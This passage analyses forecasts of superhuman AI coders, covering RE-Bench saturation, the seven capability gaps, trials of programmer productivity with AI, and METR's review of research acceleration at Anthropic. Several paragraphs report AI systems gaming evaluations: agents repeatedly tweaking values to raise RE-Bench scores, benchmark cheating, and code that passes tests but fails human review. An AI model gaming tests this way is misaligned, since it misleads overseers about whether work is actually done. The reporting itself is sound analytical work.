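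To date saturation, the forecasters fitted a logistic curve to the record scores over time. They assumed the curve would level off at a ceiling of about 2.0, and the fit reached 1.5 in 2026. In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, titotal estimated the ceiling from the data instead and found that the curve levelled off near the scores AI had already reached. If the ceiling is below 1.5, the curve never reaches saturation. titotal also found that the simulation did not use the fitted curve. It drew saturation dates from ranges the forecasters had chosen themselves. Lifland and FutureSearch each used September 2025 to January 2031, and Jurkovic used August 2025 to November 2026. The document included these ranges, but readers could easily think the curve had produced them.

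Lifland and Kokotajlo replied that a ceiling of about 0.5 made no sense because reference solutions already scored 1.0. They defended adjusting the fitted date by judgment but agreed they should have explained the adjustment better.

Later scores support what they said about the ceiling. According to Epoch AI, the record rose from 0.61 at the end of 2024 to 1.13 at the end of 2025, when Google's Gemini 3 Pro set it on five of the seven tasks. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) gives that model only 1.04, but reports 1.27 for its successor in February 2026. That is slightly above the 90th percentile of human attempts. On one problem, the newer model cut a script's running time from 300 seconds to 47, compared with 94 for the human reference solution. If scores had kept rising at their average pace since the end of 2024, they would have reached 1.5 around July 2026, though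 gains often shrink near a ceiling.

That date would fit the original curve well, but some members of the AI Futures Project had expected faster progress. The project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that in a survey about 2025, RE-Bench was Kokotajlo's worst question relative to other forecasters because he overestimated the scores.

METR's run logs, which Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench* tabulates, show a steeper rise. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed 3% of its attempts, Claude Opus 4.5 passed 62% and Claude Opus 4.6 passed 97%. A pass means roughly matching the average score humans reach in eight hours, so a model can pass nearly every time and still score below 1.5. Gemini 3 Pro passed only 35% in these logs despite averaging above 1 in Google's own tests, which suggests that results depend heavily on the number of attempts and other details of the set-up.

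### The seven gaps

The forecasters defined a series of milestones starting from saturation, each strictly harder than the one before. They estimated the time between milestones in months of AI progress at the 2024 rate. The table gives their medians, with 80% intervals in brackets.

| Gap | What the system must newly do | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | Finish month-long projects, with clear instructions and tests supplied | 18 (2–144) | 16 (1–125) | 12.7 (1.7–48) |
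| Codebase complexity | Change over 20,000 lines in codebases of over 500,000 | 3 (0.5–18) | 3 (0.5–18) | 11 (2.4–33.9) |
| Feedback | Work from a vague description, without supplied tests | 6 (0.8–45) | 3 (0.5–18) | 18.3 (1.7–58) |
| Parallel projects | Handle several codebases that interact | 1.4 (0.5–4) | 1.2 (0.5–3) | 2 (0.7–5.3) |
| Specialization | Do the actual projects of an AI company | 1.7 (0.5–6) | 0.4 (0.1–2) | 2.4 (0.5–4.7) |
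| Cost and speed | Run 30 copies per engineer, each 30 times faster | 6.9 (1–48) | 6 (1–36) | 13.5 (4.5–36) |
| Unknowns | Anything else a superhuman coder needs | 5.5 (1–30) | 3 (0.5–18) | 14.7 (2–58.8) |
| Sum of medians | | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

The last row sums the medians, which understates the total each forecaster should expect because each gap has a long upper tail. For example, Lifland's feedback gap has a median of 6 months, but a lognormal distribution with his interval has a mean of about 21 months. With several such gaps, there is a good chance that at least one will be long enough to make the total long.

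Suppose two independent gaps each take 1, 6 or 36 months with equal probability. Their medians add up to 12 months, but five of the nine equally likely combinations total 37 months or more, so the median total is 37. If the two gaps always ran short or long together, the median total would be 12. The forecasters assumed a correlation of 0.7, which falls between these two cases. If all seven of Lifland's gaps are lognormal with that correlation, the median total is a little over 50 months, compared with 42.5 for the sum of his medians.

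The forecasters had better data for the time-horizon and cost gaps than for the other five, which they estimated much less rigorously. For the horizon gap, Lifland's central estimates were an 80% horizon of about 2.7 hours for an AI that saturated RE-Bench and about 90 hours for the milestone. Going from one to the other takes five doublings, or 15 months at about three months each, which is close to the 18 months his simulation produced.

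A three-month doubling time is faster than the 4.5 months in the simpler method, and titotal objected that it didn't fit the rest of the forecast. For the horizon to go from 15 minutes in March 2025 to 2.7 hours at Lifland's median saturation date, late 2026, takes about three and a half doublings in 20 months, or nearly six months each. The horizon's growth rate would therefore suddenly double at saturation. Lifland and Kokotajlo conceded that the model might be better without RE-Bench, which was partly left over from a version that predated METR's time-horizon report.

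### Why FutureSearch expected a longer wait

FutureSearch's medians add up to 32 months more than Lifland's. They are longer by 12 months for feedback, 9 for unknowns, 8 for complexity, 7 for cost and speed, and just over one month for parallel projects and specialization combined. FutureSearch's median for the horizon gap is 5 months shorter than Lifland's and the shortest of the three. Dan Schwarz, who contributed to the FutureSearch forecast, explained the differences in *Superhuman Coders in AI 2027 - Not So Fast* (2025). His group broadly accepted the RE-Bench date, so the disagreement is almost entirely about the work that remains after it.

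Schwarz called feedback the biggest crux. AI companies train their systems on ratings from people, on ratings from models that imitate people, or on automatic checks such as software tests. FutureSearch doubted that this training would carry over to work that has no easy check. In METR's trials, AI agents ran RE-Bench's scoring function 25 to 37 times an hour, while human experts ran it 3.4 times. A substantial part of the agents' success came from adjusting starting values until the score improved. On real projects, the goals come from dozens of people whose preferences change and often go unstated.

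Schwarz also argued that if a task takes a person six months, developers could hardly build an AI to do it in much less time, since people might need that long to produce examples or check the results. Even if this is right, it supports a minimum of only about six months, a third of FutureSearch's 18.3 months.

Lifland thought that an AI that could finish very large coding projects would already have learned to cope with poor feedback, because such projects contain many vague sub-tasks. He guessed that removing repeated scored attempts would set an AI back by 1 to 18 months. He multiplied this by 2 to 10, because most real work is much harder to check than RE-Bench is even without those attempts, and then by 10% to 50%, because the earlier milestones would have closed most of the gap. Combining the ranges gave him 0.8 to 45 months. He also said that AI progress on easily checked benchmarks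 had repeatedly surprised him, while the effects on real work had been smaller than he would have expected.

Jurkovic used a similar argument and first got 12 to 24 months. He halved this to 6 to 12 months to account for the progress already made at earlier milestones. His median is only 3 months because he extended his range down to half a month, with an upper bound of 18 months, in case training on easily checked tasks also improves performance on other tasks. The model sets each median at the geometric mean of the two bounds, so the lower bound affects the median as much as the upper one. With a lower bound of two months instead, his median would have been 6 months.

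His own data also suggest a longer gap. He compared AI performance on METR's messier tasks, which tend to offer less feedback, with performance on its tidier ones. Performance on the messier tasks lagged by 15 months for tasks shorter than an hour and by 7 months for longer ones.

On complexity, Lifland treated the jump to a much larger codebase as equivalent to a fourfold increase in code, which is two doublings, or about six months. He halved that estimate because code size should grow faster when nothing else about the task gets harder. FutureSearch thought large changes to large codebases were different in kind, and that companies might need to create artificial training examples of them, which could take a long time. It also doubted there was enough data to extend the trend that far.

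The cost gap depends on how fast prices fall. Lifland relied on Epoch AI's estimate that the price of a given level of performance falls about 50-fold a year, and on an even faster fall in RE-Bench data. FutureSearch expected a fall closer to tenfold a year. In December 2025 Lifland found that he had reasoned incorrectly about how lower costs translate into more copies and higher speed. The correct calculation would have given about 23 months from Epoch's data and about 8 months from RE-Bench, compared with his original 6.9 months. FutureSearch's estimate of 13.5 months lies between the corrected figures, so it has held up better than Lifland's on this gap.

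FutureSearch allowed 14.7 months for unknowns, mainly because coordination is difficult. Even a narrow project requires someone to choose an approach, divide the work among a team of agents and put the results together. Lifland and Jurkovic gave no detailed reasons for their smaller allowances.

FutureSearch got a median of January 2032 from this model, then moved it to November 2033 to account for possible war, government intervention and trouble at the AI companies.

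### From months of progress to a date

The forecasters measured the gaps in months of progress at the 2024 rate, and they expected AI to speed up research as the gaps closed. In Lifland's median case, a superhuman coder would make algorithmic progress 8.5 times as fast as without AI. Jurkovic's figure was 5.5. They attributed half of AI progress to algorithms and half to computing power, and assumed AI assistance would speed up only the algorithmic half.

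The error in the code made the speed-up arrive too early. The table shows its effect on the sums of the medians, assuming algorithmic progress starts at 1.1 times its unaided rate. The table uses Lifland's 8.5 for FutureSearch as well.

| | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress needed, in months at the 2024 rate | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |
| Calendar months with the error | 22 | 19 | 39 |
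| Calendar months without the error | 28 | 23 | 49 |

The row with the error nearly reproduces the published dates for two of the three forecasters. Lifland's median saturation date was in late 2026, and adding 22 months gives autumn 2028, shortly before his published median of December 2028. Jurkovic's was around the start of 2026, which gives the second half of 2027. For FutureSearch, the same arithmetic gives early 2030, almost two years before its published date. Part of the difference comes from adding medians. The forecasters also assumed that growth in computing power would halve from 2029 and that growth in the research workforce would slow from about 2028, which delays late forecasts the most.

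titotal noticed the problem by running the speed-up equation backwards from 2025. It implied that AI progress was 66% faster in 2025 than in 2022, although Jurkovic had estimated that AI tools sped up algorithmic progress by only 3% to 30%. The decision to include speed-ups at all matters much more than this error, which moved the median by about nine months. By titotal's comparison, Lifland's median would have been four years later without them.

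Evidence from 2025 suggests that the speed-up began from a lower level than the forecasters assumed. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, the AI Futures Project lowered its estimate of how much AI was helping research in early 2025. Its estimates for the end of 2025 were about the same as its original estimates for the start of the scenario.

The superexponential curve matters less here than in the simpler method. When Lifland revised both models in May 2025, letting superexponential growth begin later added five months to the simpler model's median but took one month off this model's. The largest change to this model, eight months, came from better modelling of diminishing returns to research. A reader who rejects the disputed curve can still get an early date from this method, but only by accepting the forecasters' estimates of small gaps and large speed-ups.

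### Missing gaps and the agents of 2026

One critic argued in 2025 that forecasts of this kind have a poor record, because people are bad at guessing which abilities a job requires and discover new gaps once AI has closed the old ones. The critic also noted that the list left out the ability to come up with new ideas. Lifland agreed that people had made this mistake before, for example when they thought playing chess well would require general intelligence, but he replied that with earlier benchmarks it had usually been clearer that solving them would leave AI nowhere near superhuman coding. He did not think new ideas were very important for a superhuman coder, which implements experiments that others choose, and he thought AI could already produce some.

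The model's only protection against this problem is its allowance for unknowns, which makes up 9% of Jurkovic's total, 13% of Lifland's and 20% of FutureSearch's. Nobody can check those percentages in advance, but if the critic is right about the history, the smaller ones look too low. Cheating is a plausible missing gap, because a company can't hand over its code to a system that makes tests pass without solving the problem, and none of the six named gaps covers that. The forecasters had already had to drop one RE-Bench task because of cheating, and in 2026 it kept METR from getting a robust estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon.

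Coding agents have narrowed the time-horizon gap more than any other gap. The tasks in that gap's milestone come with clear instructions and tests, and Greenblatt saw AI systems complete months' worth of software in 2026 on this kind of work. METR reported in February that even its expanded set of tasks was nearly saturated. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), a METR researcher found that her January forecasts for software engineering in 2026 were much too conservative, with ten months of the year left.

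The milestone also requires 80% reliability, which agents have not shown on month-long projects. In a recent comparison, Google DeepMind lists three leading models at 61.5% to 65.8% on the agentic coding benchmark Terminal-bench 4.1, after an adjustment for cheating.

Greenblatt's trials are also the best evidence on complexity, because they involved very large projects. Lifland thinks large codebases add little difficulty once an AI can handle long tasks, and the agents' progress fits his view better than FutureSearch's. But the projects were new programs, and changing a company's existing half-million lines of code may be harder.

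Feedback remains the widest gap. METR's *June–August 2025 Progress Report* (2025) describes an agent whose code often passed all the tests on real software tasks but very rarely passed manual review. Models have improved a great deal since then, but when they designed evaluations for METR's researchers in November 2026, the researchers found none of them useful. FutureSearch was therefore right to treat feedback as the largest obstacle remaining after AI saturates RE-Bench. It is still unclear whether overcoming it will take 3 months or 18, because the count starts at saturation, which the trend in published scores puts in 2026 at the earliest.

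There is less evidence on parallel projects, specialization, and cost and speed. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir et al., 2026) shows how much human work can remain after agents saturate another benchmark, CORE-Bench, which tests whether they can reproduce the results of published research. In the study, people working with an agent were about twice as fast as people working alone. The true speedup is probably larger, since a fifth of the attempts without AI ran out of time. A superhuman coder has to be 30 times as fast as the best engineer, which is out of reach as long as a person has to take part in each task.

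## Trials and field studies of programmers who use AI

Coding uplift is the factor by which AI assistance speeds up people's software work, whereas benchmarks measure what AI systems can do on their own. An uplift of 2x means the work takes half the time. Studies outside the AI companies have reported results ranging from a slowdown to a seventeenfold increase in lines of code, partly because they measure different things.

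### How long tasks take with and without AI

Two early trials found that AI sped up coding by 21% and 56%, but they used artificial tasks such as writing a very basic web server. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) tested real work in a METR trial, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. They recruited 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. The projects were mature and averaged over a million lines of code.

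Each developer listed tasks that the project needed, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI on each task. The developers worked on 246 tasks, averaging two hours each, and reported how long each one took. When they could use AI, they mostly chose the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Because the developers defined the tasks before the coin flip, AI could not inflate the result by producing longer code or splitting the work into smaller pieces.

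Tasks took 19% longer with AI. The developers had predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and outside experts in economics and machine learning had also expected large savings. Afterwards, the developers still believed that AI had cut their time by 20%. They thought they were working at 1.25 times their unaided speed when the measured figure was 0.84, so they overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. An error this large is a reason to be cautious about the speed-ups that AI companies' employees report in surveys.

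The trial tested AI where it could help least, because these developers knew their code extremely well and their projects had high standards. Only 44% of them had used Cursor before. Becker and colleagues warned that the result might not hold in other settings or for later models.

METR started a second experiment in August 2025, which Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) describe in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*. The experiment covered more than 800 tasks and 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first trial. The speeds in the table are calculated from METR's task times, with confidence intervals in brackets.

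| Developers | Change in task time with AI | Speed relative to no AI |
|---|---|---|
| 16 in early 2025 | +19% (+2% to +39%) | 0.84x (0.72x to 0.98x) |
| 10 returning, from August 2025 | −18% (−38% to +9%) | 1.22x (0.92x to 1.61x) |
| 47 new, from August 2025 | −4% (−15% to +9%) | 1.04x (0.92x to 1.18x) |

Both of the later intervals are consistent with no effect. Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity research*, objected to posts that presented the second experiment as proof of an 18% productivity boost. METR considers the data unreliable and thinks the true speed-up was probably larger. More developers than before refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Among those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing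 to work without AI.

Leaving a few tasks out of an experiment can hide most of AI's effect. One participant admitted to avoiding tasks that would take 20 hours by hand but only two with AI. Suppose a developer has one such task and nine others that each take two hours by hand and 1.9 hours with AI. All ten take 38 hours by hand and 19.1 with AI, an uplift of 2x. If the developer withholds the long task, the experiment measures 18 hours against 17.1, an uplift of 1.05x.

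The 2x figure assumes the developer would have spent 20 hours on that task without AI, but they might not have done it at all. In that case AI let them do extra work that was worth less than 20 hours to them, rather than saving them 18 hours. This seems to be common. In *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026), engineers described much of their use of coding agents as work outside their usual tasks, including jobs they would otherwise have put off.

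METR had other measurement problems too. Some developers were less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Others worked on something else while an agent was running and found it hard to say how long the task had taken. METR is considering shorter experiments with higher pay, or having some developers work entirely without AI instead of restricting it task by task. The second option would prevent developers from withholding tasks, but even fewer might sign up.

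Newer tools have not produced a speed-up everywhere. *Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?* (2026) reports an October 2026 study in which engineers at a company used an agent over two days set aside for it. The agent did not help them finish more tasks, work faster or produce better functionality. It did worst on the tasks most like the researchers' earlier benchmark-like tests, where they had expected it to do best. The engineers' inexperience with agents was a major factor, so the results are better evidence about the first days with a tool than about its eventual value.

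### A company that doubled its output

Studies that use company records avoid the problem of developers refusing to work without AI, but they don't assign the tools at random. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests (proposed code changes that become part of the product) per engineer within a year.

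The average active developer wrote 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, a 2.09x increase. That increase includes the effects of other changes at the company. To isolate the effect of AI, He and colleagues measured how each developer's output changed after that developer adopted it, relative to developers whose AI use did not change in the same month. Their main estimate is that AI increased output 1.46x at the level of use developers had reached by April 2026. The average effect over all the months since adoption is smaller, between 1.14x and 1.42x depending on the statistical method.

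The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, so developers did not reach the target by splitting their work into smaller pull requests. The share of changes that the company later reversed did not rise. He et al. call the merge rate essentially flat, although it fell from 91% to 85%.

Neither rate is a good measure of quality, because code review had changed. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a person fell from 39% to 21%. Automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. He and his colleagues regard their estimates as an upper bound for the industry, since the company did not limit spending on AI tools and had many new projects. In code repositories created before 2022, the gain was only 12% and not statistically significant. That is consistent with the slowdown in METR's first trial, which covered only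 mature projects.

### Code, tasks, finished software and research

Wittig and Mailach (2026), in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, counted 187 different measures related to productivity in studies of AI coding assistants. For forecasting, four quantities matter most, and a large gain in one can shrink to almost nothing in the next. The numbers in this example are invented:

1. **Code output.** With AI, a developer produces five times as many lines of code, though many of them only make the same feature longer. The gain is 5x.
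2. **Task speed.** A task used to take ten hours, four of them spent writing code. AI cuts those four to one but adds an hour of checking, so the task takes eight hours. The gain is 1.25x.
3. **Finished software.** A team that used to complete 20 tasks a week can now complete 25, but its reviewers can approve only 22. The gain is 1.1x.
4. **Research speed.** A researcher used to wait two days for software and then spend three days running and interpreting an experiment. The software now takes 1.8 days, so the cycle takes 4.8 days instead of five. The gain is 1.04x.

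Even if writing the software took no time, the research cycle would still take three days, a speedup of only 1.67x. Coding uplift is therefore a poor measure of how much AI speeds up AI research.

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured the first three stages for more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main site for sharing code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from a year earlier, because many current developers use AI without leaving a public trace. The table compares output 21 to 30 weeks after adoption with the output expected without the tool. A commit is a saved set of changes, and a release is a packaged version for users.

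| Output | Autocomplete | Agents working under supervision | All tools, including autonomous agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 3.3x | 8.4x | 17.3x |
| Commits | 1.4x | 2.1x | 2.8x |
| Pull requests | 1.1x | 1.7x | 2.5x |
| Projects worked on | 1.1x | 1.3x | 1.5x |
| Releases | 1.1x | 1.2x | 1.3x |

The last column gives the paper's headline figures, a 180% increase in commits and a 30% increase in releases. These figures add up effects from different groups, including people who adopted autocomplete in 2022 and people who adopted agents in 2025, so no single group showed the full increase. Some of the gain may also reflect people adopting tools just before busy periods. When Demirer and colleagues ran the same analysis on Docker, a programming tool without AI, commits rose by 23%.

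They explain the shrinking gains with a model in which each stage combines the previous stage's output with human work, and neither can easily replace the other. If the output of one stage grows by a factor A and human effort at the next stage stays the same, the next stage's output grows by

(0.75 × A⁻³ + 0.25)^(−1/3)

The 0.75 is the weight on the previous stage's output, and the exponents reflect how poorly the two inputs substitute for each other. Demirer and colleagues chose both values to fit the autocomplete results. However large A becomes, the next stage cannot grow by more than a factor of 1.59. The table leaves out one stage, the number of files changed, so code passes through five steps before release. Over those steps, releases rise by about 9% whether there is 8.4 times as much code or an unlimited amount.

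Supervised agents raised releases by 20%, more than twice what the model predicts for a tool that only writes code. This fits the paper's explanation that agents also help with later stages, such as preparing pull requests. The model's limit applies only while people still have to do the work at those stages.

Other studies also find that people slow down the later stages. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) analysed records from 718 companies and found that AI raised coding productivity more than it raised software output. When companies used agents, reviews took longer and more changes needed revision. Producing more software does not necessarily mean that people use more of it. Demirer and colleagues found that the number of new iPhone apps rose from 30,000–50,000 a month to about 100,000 by April 2026, but total ratings for new apps did not increase. The extra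 apps may be worse, or people may have no time for them.

### What the results imply for forecasts

A randomised trial can show whether a particular tool made the programmers who took part faster or slower on the tasks they submitted. The field studies can support a similar claim if the people they compare would have followed the same trend without the tool. Neither kind of study can show when AI will be able to do all the tasks that still need a person.

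If AI does a share p of the work instantly and the rest takes as long as before, the uplift is 1/(1 − p). An uplift of 1.2x then means that AI does 17% of the work, 2x means 50%, and 20x means 95%. These figures don't measure how hard the remaining work is. A trial could find an uplift of 2x at two companies today. AI might master the remaining half of the work within two years at one of them, but still be unable to do a few of the remaining tasks at the other for a decade.

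Sceptics can point out that the most careful trial found that AI slowed programmers down, though the participants believed it had sped them up, and that METR's later intervals do not rule out zero effect. They can add that better benchmark scores may not make developers more productive. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) found that better models did not help more. It notes that earlier trials could not show this either way because they compared having AI with not having it.

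The evidence conflicts on whether newer models have larger effects. Demirer and colleagues followed people who adopted Claude Code soon after its launch and found that its effect on commits rose sharply after the release of Claude Opus 4.5. Another study, by He and colleagues, could not separate the effect of new models from other changes over time, because a made-up release date showed as large an effect as the real ones.

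Forecasters with short timelines start from the bias that METR described. According to the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo treats 1.04x as roughly a lower bound and puts the coding uplift at AI companies at 2x, partly because of employee surveys. The choice between these figures matters because he extrapolates the extra speed (the uplift minus one). Going from 0.04 to 1 takes 4.6 doublings, or nearly two years at the five-month doubling time he assumes. METR's trials can't be used to estimate that doubling time because the extra speed in the first one was negative.

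METR's selection problem is a good reason to think 1.04x is too low, but it does not support 2x in particular. METR says the problem affects a minority of developers and tasks, which limits the bias. It also calls its data very weak evidence for how much the speed-up has grown. The trials tested open-source developers, whose work and tools differ from those inside an AI company.

Sceptics and forecasters with short timelines disagree most about the human stages that slow the delivery of finished software. Sceptics think review is a bottleneck that limits the effect of even large coding gains. Forecasters with short timelines expect AI to take over review as well, and can cite the company where automated review spread to 84% of pull requests without a rise in reversed changes. But counting reversals captures only the faults that people notice soon, and He and colleagues could not measure defects,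 outages or how hard the new code will be to maintain.

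## Evidence from inside the AI companies

Trials on open-source projects and at ordinary software firms can't show how much AI speeds up work at the companies that build it. Those companies have stronger models than the public, run them with far more computing power and use them to develop AI itself. They also decide what outsiders may see. In November 2026 METR, after eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data, concluded that the company's progress had roughly doubled in speed. The same month the writer Ramez Naam used data from OpenAI and Google to argue that AI is much worse at real research work than benchmark-based forecasts imply.

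### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times the old rate. Most of the METR staff who worked on the project hold this view, but some disagreement remains. METR notes that a large acceleration would be surprising because research has diminishing returns and progress depends on growth in computing power, so other inputs would have to grow remarkably fast.

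METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people and included about 15 interviews. The staff saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, training compute, records of algorithmic efficiency, staff numbers, spending on AI agents and forecasts for a future model. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive. METR's staff did not try the unreleased models themselves, as *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out, and did not ask to.

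The main public measurement is AECI, Anthropic's in-house version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimates that Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, so the company made roughly two years of its earlier progress in one. The estimate depends on which models METR includes and how it fits the trend:

| Estimate | Pace relative to the earlier rate |
|---|---|
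| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9x (95% interval 1.5x to 2.8x) |
| Anthropic's models, other choices of analysis | 1.1x to 2.9x |
| Models from all developers | 1.4x |
| METR's overall judgment | about 2x (1.3x or 3x unsurprising) |

Unreleased models account for part of the result. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three, whose training ended between July and October. Anthropic had put the acceleration at 1.7x in its documentation for the model Haiku 5.5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR got a higher figure because it added newer models.

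METR suggests that the lower result for all developers could mean Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, in which case part of the 1.9x comes from a slow baseline. It could also mean that Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Naam favours something like the first explanation, since he thinks much of Anthropic's publicly visible acceleration came from catching up with its competitors. METR also lists an unusually slow period from 2023 to 2025 among the reasons its estimate could be too high.

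dprkay, a reader of METR's graph, replotted its data in *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) and suggested that they also fit a one-time jump when Anthropic built Claude Mythos, its largest type of model, followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before. If so, part of the year's gain would not recur, but growth would still have sped up substantially.

AECI also favours tasks that are easy to check, so it could overstate progress on other work. For this reason, METR limits its conclusion to well-specified tasks and says it is unsure how far the acceleration extends beyond them. But METR also reports signs that AECI has sometimes understated growth in real-world impact, and that some growth rates have risen further in recent months.

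The result was larger than some specialists expected. METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, according to thezvi, and Greenblatt had expected only 1.15x to 1.3x for the year. Several forecasters moved their dates earlier after the report.

### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR guesses that AI causes about 80% of the acceleration as of October 2026, but calls this figure substantially uncertain. Other factors probably played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

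The guess can be used to calculate how much AI speeds up progress, which is the factor forecasting models need. If Anthropic's pace has doubled and AI supplies 80% of the increase, then without AI's added contribution Anthropic would be progressing at 1.2 times its old pace. AI therefore multiplies its progress by 2/1.2, or about 1.7. With the same 80% share, an overall acceleration of 1.3x implies a factor of about 1.2, and 3x implies about 2.1. These factors slightly understate the speedup relative to a world without AI, because AI already helped a little during the baseline period.

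METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Other explanations besides AI remain, because a company can also hire more researchers, buy more data or run more experiments. Naam reports in *The Real World vs the Graphs* that the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. Their analysis doesn't establish how much came from AI. The effects of inputs and AI may overlap, since money spent on running AI agents is both an input and a use of AI.

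New training methods are another possible cause. In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of AI capability and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. But companies began releasing these models in 2024, so much of their effect should already be in METR's baseline. They explain the faster progress of 2024 and 2025 better than they explain a further acceleration at Anthropic after October 2025.

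Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people. It cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, though researchers described "signs of life" that suggest it might soon. An acceleration of 2x therefore does not show that Anthropic has an automated coder, because a company could get that speedup while still depending on its human researchers.

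METR saw no evidence of a significant bottleneck in algorithms, data, or computing power for training or experiments that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. It is not confident in this finding, and its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information. The finding matters for forecasts because AI that speeds up research should produce better AI, which would speed up research again unless a bottleneck prevented it. METR sees a significant risk of this further acceleration.

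### What Anthropic withheld

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the report in exchange for giving METR access. METR submitted about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Readers can examine the index scores but not much of the other evidence behind METR's judgment.

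thezvi takes this to mean that a stronger case exists than the one METR was allowed to publish. METR's own description gives less support for that. It says much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's are unsure how to combine them. Publishing everything would let others weigh the evidence, but they might still disagree.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that revealing what drives the speed-up would help other companies go faster. He said many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He also promised a report "in the coming weeks" with Anthropic's own analysis, including where the company stands in relation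 to its Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules for handling dangerous capabilities.

In an earlier risk report, from August, Anthropic gave the public less detail about how much AI was speeding up research than it gave METR, which read the confidential version. According to Brinsa, the public version described a significant speed-up of less than twofold, while the confidential version gave a central estimate of just under 2x. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered a true value above 2x plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one of the company's leading indicators implied a 1.97x speed-up. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR as saying that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

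A company with thresholds in its safety rules has a reason to care whether a figure is 1.97 or 2, even though the difference is trivial as a measurement. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public in November, which gave it a reason to appear fast. Because of these opposing incentives, its own figures could err in either direction.

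METR has ties to Anthropic. It took no payment but accepted free use of the company's models, and it acknowledges that it could lose access in future if it criticises redactions. One team member declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. Midway through the project, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between capabilities and safety. None of this suggests that METR got the acceleration wrong, but no second team has been able to repeat the analysis.

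### Anthropic's measurements of its own work

Anthropic has published three kinds of figures about its use of AI, and all have risen faster than AECI. The first kind measures code output. In *When AI builds itself*, published in June, Anthropic reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

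METR researcher Thomas Kwa (2026) concluded from an eightfold increase in code that coding agents alone had more than doubled the typical researcher's effective output, assuming that the new code is as good and as concise as the old. A standard economic model illustrates this kind of argument. In the model, total output is multiplied by the increase in code raised to the power of coding's share of the work. If coding makes up a third of the work, eight times as much code gives 8^(1/3), or twice the output. If half of the new code is padding, useful code increases only fourfold and output rises to about 1.6 times its original level.

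Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions and conclusion. The assumption about code quality is the hardest to accept, because AI tends to increase the number of lines of code far more than the amount of finished software. Even if Kwa is right about researchers, progress could speed up by less than twofold, since researchers also need computing power for their experiments.

The second kind of figure comes from informal polls on the company's Slack. In October, employees who used the best internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. A few months earlier, employees had reported half that, or about 6 times, for Claude Mythos 5.

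METR treats these polls as very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company by as much. In an earlier review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) criticised a staff survey for its sample size, its framing and its lack of detailed questions, and noted that people find it hard to answer such surveys accurately. Developers in METR's first trial overestimated their speed by a factor of 1.5. Dividing the October answers by that factor would still leave them at 8x.

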